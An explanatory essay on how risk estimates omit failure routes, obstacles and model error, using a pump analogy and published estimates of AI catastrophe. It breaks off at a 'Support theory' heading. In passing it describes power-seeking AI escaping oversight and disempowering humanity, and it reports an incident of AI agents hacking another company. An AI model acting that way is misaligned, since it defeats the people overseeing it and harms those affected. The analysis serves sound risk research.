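# Allowing for unlisted failure routes and a wrong model in risk estimates

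## What a risk estimate leaves out

A risk estimate gives the probability of a bad outcome over some period. When the outcome is rare or has never happened, an analyst usually lists the ways it could come about, gives each a probability and combines them. The estimate can be wrong because the list is incomplete or because the analyst misunderstands the problem. Engineers, physicists and forecasters have developed ways to allow for both sources of error, which now matter a good deal in the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

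Suppose the owner of a building wants to know whether the basement, which a pump keeps dry, will flood in the coming year. An engineer inspects the pump and finds three faults that could stop it: the motor burning out (2%), the shaft seal leaking into the motor (1%), and debris blocking the intake (3%). She adds the figures and reports 6% as "the chance that the pump fails".

The engineer has calculated the chance that the pump fails in one of the three ways she thought of, but has reported it as the chance that the pump fails in any way. Adding the three probabilities also introduces a small error, because it counts any year with two faults twice. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97), or about 5.9%, rather than 6%.

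### Routes, obstacles and the two estimates

Pump failure is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several routes is enough to cause it. The seal fault, one of those routes, is *conjunctive*, meaning that several conditions must all hold. The seal must leak, which happens in 10% of years, and the leak must then reach the motor, which happens in one leak out of ten. That second figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has occurred. It is written P(motor wet | seal leaks), where the bar means "given". Multiplying the two figures gives the engineer's 1%. Adding a route can raise the probability of a disjunctive outcome but never lower it, so an analyst who forgets a route may underestimate the risk. Forgetting a condition may lead to an overestimate, because adding a condition can only lower the probability of a conjunctive outcome.

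A *listed route* is a way the bad outcome could happen that the analyst names and gives a probability. An *unlisted route* is one she does not name. An *obstacle* is anything that would stop a route from leading to the bad outcome, whether or not she has named it.

The engineer's 6% is an *inside-model estimate*, the probability an argument gives assuming the argument is sound. If X is the bad outcome and A is "the argument is sound", this estimate is P(X | A). The owner needs the *overall estimate*, P(X), which also allows for omissions and for *argument failure* (not-A), meaning that the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate is wrong in a way that matters to the result.

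### Three kinds of omission

Suppose the pump runs on mains electricity, and there is a 4% chance of a power cut long enough to stop it during the year. The engineer inspected the machine but never thought about the supply. This is an unlisted route, and including it raises the total from 5.9% to about 9.7%. If she had suspected that her list was incomplete, she could have reserved some probability for "everything else" without knowing what was missing. That category is called the *catch-all*. The term also refers to the probability an analyst sets aside for unlisted routes while assuming the rest of the model is right.

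People who write about AI catastrophe often acknowledge that their lists are incomplete. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, named engineered viruses and cyberattacks in a BBC interview, then added that there were "countless other ways", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. РБК-Україна's *95 сценаріїв катастрофи через ШІ* describes a review of 3,184 documents that found 58 with at least one complete path to an existential outcome and extracted 95 scenarios. The review still calls its list incomplete and warns that the number of scenarios in a category does not indicate how probable that category is.

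Some question formats have no catch-all option. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models how likely an AI catastrophe was and what its primary cause would be. The models had to pick one of four causes: malicious use, competitive pressure, organizational failure, or loss of control over AI. Loss of control accounted for 88% of the answers. Because "other" was not offered, the result cannot show how much weight the models would have given it. The four categories are broad enough to cover most routes, but choosing a category doesn't require having thought of every route in it.

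Now suppose that a caretaker, unknown to the engineer, clears the intake screen every Friday and catches two out of three blockages before they stop the pump. His work is an unlisted obstacle that cuts the intake route from 3% to 1% and the original total from 5.9% to about 4%. A catch-all can't express this correction, because it is a probability and cannot be negative. The engineer has to multiply the intake route's 3% by the one-in-three chance that a blockage gets past the caretaker.

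Disputes about AI and biological weapons often concern obstacles of this sort. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the sequence, temperature, ordering and environment must all be right, and that one mistake ruins the result. An analyst who gave the virus route a probability without considering those steps has probably set it too high. It is harder to say how much too high, because later systems may overcome obstacles that stop today's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests in the same report that a self-improving system might do the work itself in an automated laboratory.

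The last omission is more fundamental, because it concerns the choice of what to model. Suppose the basement actually drains by gravity through an old pipe, and the pump has moved no water for years. Even if the engineer's three figures are correct and the model includes the power cut and the caretaker, the result has almost nothing to do with flooding. This wrong frame is one form of argument failure, and an arithmetic slip would be another.

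Adding a term to the sum or a factor to a route won't correct a wrong frame. The engineer has to estimate how likely her argument is to fail and how likely a flood would be if it did. That probability of a flood is the *probability if the argument fails*, P(X | not-A). She might base it on her *prior*, the probability she would hold without the argument, which here might come from how often basements on the same street flood. The overall estimate is an average of the inside-model estimate and the probability if the argument fails, weighted by how likely the argument is to hold and to fail. It can be above or below 6%.

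AI researchers disagree about how to model AI risk as well as about the probabilities within a model. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool and is associated with the belief that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly. The other treats advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps by which an AI system escapes oversight and seizes power has already assumed the agent view. If the tool view is right, adjusting the individual steps will not bring the estimate close to the truth. An analyst who lists only accidents and misuse has the same problem if the agent view is right. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote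 to replied, and the clusters are correlations between answers, so the survey is evidence that both views have serious supporters but provides little evidence about which is correct.

An analyst who senses that something is missing and adds a few percentage points is treating the omission as an unlisted failure route. Sometimes that is right. But with the caretaker, the addition moves the estimate in the wrong direction, and with the gravity drain, it adjusts a number that measured something else. Researchers disagree about whether allowing for the unknown tends to raise an estimate or move it toward the middle, and the answer depends partly on which omission they have in mind.

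### A poorly known number is a different problem

Suppose the engineer took her 2% for the motor from a record of fifty similar motors, one of which burned out within a year. That is little evidence, so the true rate could be well below 1% or several times higher than 2%. This is *parameter uncertainty*, in which the model is right but a number in it is poorly known. Data from more motors would narrow the range.

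Parameter uncertainty also affects an estimate differently from an omission. If the engineer thinks the motor's yearly burnout rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, her probability that it burns out next year is still 2%. Doubt about the rate widens the range around her figure but doesn't change the figure, provided she has averaged over that range. Adding an omitted failure route, such as a power cut, does change the figure, and can move it outside the stated range, because that range reflects only doubt about motors, seals and intakes. A wide error bar can therefore give false comfort, since it seems to allow for every kind of uncertainty but covers only the quantities that the analyst put in the model.

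*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses a half-seen die to illustrate a case between a poorly known number and a missing route. An observer has seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, she might put the probability of a star at 1/3. The share of the die she knows to favor a star is 1/6, and the share that could favor one is 4/6. Lohn calls these last two figures Belief and Plausibility, and the gap between them measures ignorance as distinct from the randomness of the roll. A single reported probability doesn't show this gap. An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence, with 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. She may instead have almost none, with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown, and still arrive at 25% because the little evidence she has splits one to three.

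Lohn's observer at least knows that the die has six faces. Someone with an incomplete list of failure routes doesn't know how many routes are missing, and someone with the wrong model is studying something that doesn't determine the outcome.

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Pumps break often, so a maintenance firm that keeps records will eventually see one fail in a way its checklist omitted, and will add it to the list. Even for some disasters that nobody has witnessed, related events supply data. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts this with AI, where the analyst has neither similar past events to count nor a well-tested theory to calculate from. The essay concludes that governments should not rely on AI risk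 estimates at all. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that experience will not correct the list of AI failure routes in time.

A forecaster's record on other questions is also a poor test of how well they estimate very small risks. Normal Tech compares two hypothetical forecasters of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Under logarithmic scoring, a standard way to grade forecasts, the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of a better score than the second.

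AI also changes while people are estimating its risks, whereas a pump's faults stay much the same from year to year. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described companies that had begun in 2026 to let AI agents contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, and an incident that summer in which some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. An analyst listing failure routes for a chatbot that only answers questions would have had little reason to include such an attack. Surveys also go out of date quickly. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Over three rounds of that survey, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 (asked in 2022)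 to 2047 (2023) and then 2042 (2024).

With so little to check them against, the estimates run from well under 1% to above 90%. The Forecasting Research Institute polled an expert panel in May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, if AI progress is slow. Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (November 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, put the chance of human extinction within a century at 99.9%, if the course of development does not change radically.

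Those two figures measure different risks, which explains some of the gap. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that people use the shorthand "p(doom)" for extinction, for the collapse of civilization and for humanity's loss of control over society. Many of the most quoted numbers are also conditional. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower if he expects either. In the Forecasting Research panel, the median expert gave 2% by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepted both numbers, and who gave slow progress a 75% chance and rapid progress 25%, would have an overall estimate of 4%.

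The disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question. Kauk reanalyzed 1,321 AI researchers' answers to a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. Svenska Dagbladet later asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about one defined outcome before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a further group thought too little is known to give a number.

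Anyone who gives an overall estimate at either end of this range is making a strong claim about what it omits, even if unintentionally. If 99.9% is an overall estimate, it leaves only one chance in a thousand for all the obstacles that nobody listed and all the ways in which the argument could be wrong and humanity survive. An overall estimate of 0.08% implies that all the unlisted routes together have a probability of less than one in a thousand.

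Agreement would not prove that a list is complete, either. Kauk's language models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did, with a median of 10% and the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published expert polls. If so, all 241 answers would leave out any failure route that people haven't written about.

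Turning a figure like the engineer's 6% into an overall estimate takes several steps, and their order matters. The analyst first checks the list for missing routes and obstacles, since she can try to estimate directly any that she can name. She then adds a catch-all estimate for the routes she still cannot name. Next, she separately judges how likely the argument as a whole is to fail, because she estimated the catch-all assuming the rest of the model was right. She combines the results and reports the overall estimate alongside the inside-model one, so that readers can see how much of it comes from the adjustments. When an unlisted route turns up, she revises both the list and the catch-all.

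## Checking an estimate for missing routes and missing obstacles

An analyst can look for omissions in an estimate by asking five questions. What exactly is the outcome, and by what date? How do the steps combine to produce it? Is each step necessary? What else could produce the outcome? What else could prevent it? The question about the outcome comes first because an analyst can't tell whether a route to the outcome is missing until the outcome is defined.

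Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wrote down every step of his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and put a number on each. That makes his estimate a good one to practice on.

### The outcome and the structure

Carlsmith estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 that results from AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. He excludes cases in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, and cases in which a system with bad objectives does the damage without seeking power. These exclusions are not faults in his estimate, but if someone quotes his figure as the chance of any kind of AI catastrophe, the excluded cases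 become missing routes to that broader outcome.

Engineers often draw a *fault tree* to show how steps combine. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the analyst starts from the unwanted event and works down to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees to map how a self-improving AI might seize control from humanity. The trees' structure came from published work, so they were unlikely to include a route that nobody had written about.

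Carlsmith's argument amounts to a single AND gate with six premises. It concerns what he calls APS systems. These have *advanced* capabilities, meaning that they beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make *plans* in pursuit of objectives and are *strategically aware* enough to understand what gaining power would do for them. He gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last two columns of the table follow from his numbers.

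| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the premises above | Product so far | Chance that the chain first fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
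| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith reports the product as about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so a reader can't tell whether he had changed his mind about the premises or about routes they don't cover. Small changes to the premises would have been enough, since raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% brings the product to 10%. Carlsmith's own low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

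### Ways around a step

A step is necessary only if the outcome can't happen without it. For three of his own premises, Carlsmith describes a way the outcome could happen even if the premise were false. A system that lacks one of the APS properties might still seek power. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even if the incentives to build them were weak. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, even if nobody found it attractive to deploy.

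The trillion-dollar premise is harder to bypass, since disempowering all of humanity would surely do that much damage. The disempowerment premise is less secure, because an AI system's failed attempt to take power might wreck civilization beyond recovery and leave nobody in control.

Because there are ways around his premises, Carlsmith calls his product a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. If L is the event that a listed route leads to the outcome X, then

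P(X) = P(L) + P(X and not L),

and the second term can't be negative. The bound depends on the listed probabilities being right. If Carlsmith has set his premises too high, the true risk could be below 5% even with several routes missing.

The last column of the table shows how large that second term could be. The chain first fails at premise 3 in about 31% of cases. If 3% of those cases ended in a power-seeking catastrophe anyway, the total would rise by 0.9 percentage points. The same 3% applied to premise 2 would add only 0.4 points, because the chain first fails there less often. It makes sense to search hardest for routes to catastrophe that bypass the premises most likely to fail.

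Carlsmith says he would add "a percentage point or two" for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit his premises, and calls the adjustment unprincipled. His estimate gives about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false, so the adjustment implies a 1–2% chance of such a catastrophe if one is false. This is consistent with his remark that he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of them was false.

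In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. He worked from a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably a bit low, partly because catastrophe could happen without all three premises being true. When Carlsmith asked which cases he had in mind, they were mostly accidental deployments, according to a summary of the reply, plus a general category of strange and surprising exceptions to Carlsmith's conditions.

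Soares also objects to the form of the argument. A list of premises that must all be true presents catastrophe as conjunctive, when it may be more natural to see it as disjunctive, with any one of several routes being enough. On that view, the 95% of cases in which some premise fails contain many other routes to catastrophe, and a reader who sees only the product of the premises' probabilities will assume those cases are safe.

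However, the objection explains little of the gap between 5% and 77%. Soares's estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the chance that APS systems are feasible, 2.7 times for the chance that making them safe is much harder, and almost 5 times for the chance that they then cause a catastrophe. Most of the disagreement is about steps that both men listed, as Soares says, so finding more routes would not settle it.

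### What else could prevent the outcome

An unlisted obstacle, like the caretaker who clears the pump's intake screen, makes the estimate too high. If it stops a fraction *s* of the cases in which a route would otherwise lead to catastrophe, the analyst should multiply that route's probability by 1 − *s*. Most estimates probably omit some routes and some obstacles, in which case the product is neither a lower nor an upper bound. An obstacle that stopped one catastrophe in four would cut Carlsmith's 5.1% to 3.9%, and missing routes worth 1.3 percentage points would bring it back to about 5.1%.

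Before lowering an estimate to account for a missing obstacle, the analyst has to check that the estimate doesn't already include it. An obstacle is missing only if the person who made the estimate would have lowered it after hearing about the obstacle. Carlsmith gives the disempowerment premise only 40% partly because he thinks the world might respond in time after a trillion dollars of damage. Earlier in his report, he describes how accidents could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and outright bans. A critic who treats regulation as a missing obstacle and multiplies by another factor would count it twice.

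Multiplying by 1 − *s* also assumes that the obstacle leaves everything else unchanged. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe a case where it doesn't. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without the disaster, which might have prompted a ban, AI development continues, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. An analyst who adds an obstacle should therefore check whether it weakens any of the others.

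### Starting from survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build their whole estimate from obstacles, which they describe in four "survival stories". In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. Under *oversight*, people reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would lead them to destroy humanity.

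Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The authors call this a "Swiss cheese" model, a term from accident prevention, where each layer of protection has holes and a disaster has to pass through all of them. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying together each story's chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed. If every story has a 10% chance of success, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With a 50% chance each it is 6.25%, and with 90% it is one in ten thousand.

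Suppose there is a fifth, unlisted way to survive, which also has a 10% chance of success if the other four fail. The probability of destruction then falls from 66% to 0.9⁵, or 59%. An incomplete list of survival stories therefore overstates the risk, because the survival-story product counts unlisted futures as destruction, whereas Carlsmith's product counts them as survival.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the article, describes this as a reversal of the usual reasoning. The decision-maker first assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for outcomes in which something saves it. Cappelen and colleagues prefer this starting point because skeptics have to explain how humanity will survive, instead of just calling each story of destruction speculative.

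They conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still has a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To put the risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. Carlsmith's first estimate was also about 5%, but missing failure routes can only raise it, whereas a missing survival story would lower the other figure. A story that worked in one of every five cases where the listed stories fail would bring that figure down to 4%, so "at least 5%" holds only if the list of stories is close to complete.

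Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that one could add a category for other survival stories, but they doubt that it would support strong optimism. Their numbers support this doubt, since the extra category would need a success rate above 99.9% to lower the risk from 66% to one in ten thousand. A fifth story with a 10% chance of success would lower it only to 59%. Even that drop may be too large, because it assumes that the fifth story keeps its 10% chance after the other four have failed. A treaty to shut down dangerous systems, for example, would probably fail for many of the same reasons as a research ban.

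The two 5% figures also don't amount to agreement, because they cover different periods and outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they appeal to that length of time in their replies to critics. Their outcome includes extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, but not a world in which AI holds political power while people run their own lives. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, and he would probably count that world as a catastrophe if the loss of power were permanent.

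Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes the structure of the survival-story model. He argues that someone with no view about the layers should put the probability of destruction higher than it might first appear, because of how the layers relate to one another. Such a person could assign even odds at each of the four layers, which gives a 6.25% probability of destruction, or equal odds to each of the five possible endings, four of survival and one of destruction, which gives 20%.

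Grossi also argues that any estimate of this type is subject to two kinds of uncertainty, which he calls option uncertainty and state-space uncertainty. In decision theory, option uncertainty is usually doubt about what a given choice would lead to, and state-space uncertainty is doubt about whether the list of relevant ways the world could be is complete. A fifth layer labeled "other" includes state-space uncertainty in the calculation but doesn't determine how large it should be.

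An analyst can see how much she has left undescribed by listing both the routes to catastrophe and the ways of avoiding it, then estimating the combined probability of each list. Suppose that, for the same outcome and date, the routes to catastrophe total 5% and the ways of avoiding it total 70%. The other 25% covers futures she hasn't described. Depending on how much of that 25% she assigns to catastrophe, the risk is anywhere from 5% to 30%. This range resembles the gap between Belief and Plausibility in Lohn's example of the half-seen die.

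### The multiple stage fallacy and its reverse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term *multiple stage fallacy* for making almost any outcome look improbable by splitting it into many steps, giving each a middling probability and multiplying them. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky and lists three ways a many-step argument can go wrong. People may fail to update on the earlier steps when they judge the later ones. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. The conclusion may also be true even though some of the steps are false, because there can be ways around a step.

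Failing to update on earlier steps can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. An analyst who judges each step separately gives it a 50% chance and multiplies to get 12.5%. The true probability is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26%. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably careless, so the analyst should give the second step a 68% chance and, if that also happens, the third a 76% chance.

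Accounting for correlations between parameters gets harder as a model grows. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Carlsmith's six premises form 15. Most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

Reluctance to assign high probabilities distorts an estimate most when there are many steps. If ten steps each have a 99% chance of happening, all ten will happen about 90% of the time. Someone who never assigns a probability above 80% would estimate 11%.

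None of this makes multiplication invalid. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the *chain rule* of probability, and it holds for any number of steps, however strongly they depend on one another. If the answer is wrong, at least one input is wrong or at least one step was unnecessary.

Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single broad claim can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some outcomes do depend on many conditions. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he says he doesn't think giving up decomposition is a solution.

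He also tried the argument in other forms. The three-premise version gives a risk of 4.6%, against 5.1% for the original, and the versions where he estimated the chance of things going well also imply a risk of about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps didn't bias him, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent across the versions.

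The reverse error comes from combining many routes whose estimated probabilities are all slightly too high. If 20 independent routes to a disaster each have a true probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 2%. An analyst who is uneasy about writing anything below 1% will give each route 1% and report 18%. The effect is larger for the 95 AI catastrophe scenarios that the review mentioned earlier extracted from published documents. Assuming independence, the total would be 62% at 1% each and 9% at 0.1% each. Few people have any basis for choosing between 1% and 0.1% for a single scenario, yet the choice changes the total by more than 50 percentage points. Many of the scenarios probably overlap too, so simply adding them up would count the same future more than once.

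Listing ways to survive can lead to the same mistake in the optimistic direction. Someone who thinks up 22 far-fetched ways for humanity to survive, and gives each a 10% chance just to avoid dismissing it, will estimate the risk at below 10%. An analyst can test for both errors by merging some of the steps and estimating again, and then by starting from the opposite outcome. If the answer changes a lot, it depends too much on how she divided the problem.

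### Searching for omissions

Analysts looking for missing routes often begin with a checklist of hazards. *The AI risk repository* (2024) based its classification of causes on an earlier scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, who sorted dangerous AI by timing and cause. The danger can arise before or after deployment, and it can come from people acting on purpose, people making mistakes, the environment, or the system itself. An analyst can check an estimate against each of the eight resulting categories. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about deployed systems, so an analyst checking it against the pre-deployment categories would ask about a system that escapes during testing. Carlsmith's remark about accidental deployment covers some of these cases, but the attack in the summer of 2026 by agents inside OpenAI suggests that they should have their own probability.

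A checklist can omit things as easily as an estimate can. Some authors try to avoid this by using categories that logically cover every case. *TASRA* (2023) sorts societal harms from AI into six types with what it calls an exhaustive decision tree. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, first ask whether anyone intended to kill. They sort intentional cases by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system, and put all other cases in a fifth category. They conclude that humanity's survival requires preventing all five kinds of event.

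An exhaustive classification can guarantee that no category is missing, but the analyst still has to put a probability on each one. She will probably judge a category like "nobody intended it" by the two or three examples she thinks of, and experiments on incomplete lists suggest that she will set the figure too low. The classification is most useful for showing which categories contain no worked-out routes.

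Tracing paths both forward from a system and backward from a harm can find routes that a list of components would miss. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts the risk assessment used for nuclear plants to AI. The assessor works through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, she asks what harm could come from the system being good at something or bad at it. She then traces how the system could lead to that harm, and works back from the harm to whatever would make it possible.

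The engineer with the basement pump worked only forward from the pump's parts. If she had started from water on the floor and asked how water gets into and out of the basement, she would have had a good chance of finding the old drain.

Another approach is to write out complete scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends adapting several engineering tools for this. One is *failure mode and effects analysis*, in which the analyst asks how each component could fail and what would follow. Another is the *bow-tie diagram*, which shows causes on the left, the dangerous event in the middle and consequences on the right. The analyst marks the barriers on both sides of the event, so the diagram is especially good for finding obstacles that an estimate left out.

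Adding up the risks of representative scenarios doesn't give the total risk unless someone also estimates what share of the total those scenarios represent. Jackson and colleagues describe a six-step method by Murray and colleagues that classifies attacks by attacker, target and means, then picks representative scenarios to quantify. This keeps the work manageable, but the sum leaves out every scenario that wasn't picked.

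Organizations can also ask outsiders to challenge an estimate. One team might look for missing routes and another for missing obstacles, with each writing its list before seeing the other's. The exchange between Carlsmith and Soares was an informal search for missing routes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looked for obstacles instead. She set out the standard argument for existential risk from AI and listed the gaps she saw in it, each of which is a possible obstacle, or a reason to doubt that a step will happen.

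Such reviewers are rarely independent. Soares most often mentioned accidental deployment, a kind of route that Carlsmith had already named. This could mean that there are few other routes close to Carlsmith's argument, or that the two men had learned about the subject from the same people. Carlsmith thanks Soares, Grace and Yudkowsky for input on earlier stages of the report, and writes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. A team of biologists, military planners or economists who had never read the report might find fewer plausible additions, but a short list from them would be better evidence that little was missing.

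Recent work on AI risk modeling gives little reason to think that existing lists are complete. Touzet and colleagues call the published scenarios helpful but "not yet comprehensive". Most cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they usually don't trace the whole path from the source of the danger to the harm. Touzet and colleagues also warn against relying on *safety cases* (structured arguments that a particular system is safe), because these don't aim to cover every scenario.

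Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reached a similar view in 2026. Traditional risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most of the ways a system could fail before it does. This assumption works reasonably well for a reactor with known components and a limited range of operating conditions, but general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that are hard to list in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider coverage of the full range of risks one of the field's open questions. They also warn that an estimate can be too high as well as too low if it leaves out the interactions between AI systems, the people who use them and the defenses of their targets.

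## Why people make the catch-all too small

After searching for missing routes, an analyst still has to decide how much probability to leave for the ones she didn't find. People tend to leave too little, and the best-known evidence comes from an experiment about cars.

### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". One group of experienced mechanics saw a version with seven main branches: a battery without enough charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". More specific causes appeared under each branch. The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

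A second group of mechanics did the same with a *pruned* tree that lacked three of the main branches. Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't change why cars break down, so the cases from the missing branches should have gone to "all other problems". Suppose, hypothetically, that mechanics with the full tree put 8 cases under "all other problems" and 40 under the three branches missing from the pruned tree. The second group should then have put 48 under "all other problems". In the actual experiment, the category grew by only about half as much as it should have. With these figures, it would have grown to 28, and the other 20 cases would have gone to the branches still on the diagram. People who weren't mechanics made a much larger error.

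Fischhoff and colleagues also changed how much detail the tree contained. Adding more specific causes, throughout the tree or under some of its branches, changed people's answers only slightly. Splitting one branch into two made people think it was more important.

The experiment compared the two groups' answers with each other, not with repair records. The groups can't both be right, but the mechanics who saw the full tree may have overestimated the branches it listed. "Too small" therefore means smaller than the full-tree group's answers imply. That group's figure for "all other problems" may also have been wrong.

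Even so, the result should worry anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Mechanics often see cars that won't start, yet they moved only about half of the missing cases to the right category, and nobody has that kind of experience with AI catastrophes.

### Why the missing cases go elsewhere

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, distinguish three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. *Availability* is how easily examples come to mind. If people use it to judge how common a cause is, they will underestimate causes that aren't in the diagram.

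Under the *ambiguity* explanation, people remember the missing causes but count them under other branches, because the boundaries between branches are unclear. Someone who sees no branch for the ignition system might reasonably count a bad spark plug under "other engine problems". Under the *credibility* explanation, people may assume that a competent author would have listed all the important causes, and conclude that the rest must be minor.

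People may also start by dividing the total equally. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses a proposal by Fox and Rottenstreich that people begin from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed alternative the same probability. Each branch would then start with about 14 cases out of 100 when there are seven branches, and 25 when there are four. Removing three of the seven branches would therefore add about 11 cases to the starting estimate for "All other problems", however many breakdowns the missing branches accounted for. Splitting one of the seven branches in two would similarly raise its starting share from about 14 cases to 25, because it would now count as two branches out of eight.

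None of these explanations fully fits the 1978 results. Availability explains why mechanics did better than other people, since they can think of more causes. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the mechanics' own error, because they already know that cars have ignition systems. Adding detail to a tree should also have had a large effect if people mainly needed reminders. Equal division explains the effect of splitting a branch, but doesn't by itself explain why expertise helped.

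People probably make the catch-all too small for more than one reason, and the reasons call for different remedies. Reminders help people who have forgotten a route, and clearer definitions help those who have put one in the wrong category. If readers trust the list too much, its author should tell them that it is incomplete. If people are dividing the total equally among the categories, the analyst can ask again with a different number of categories and see whether the answers change.

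### Support theory

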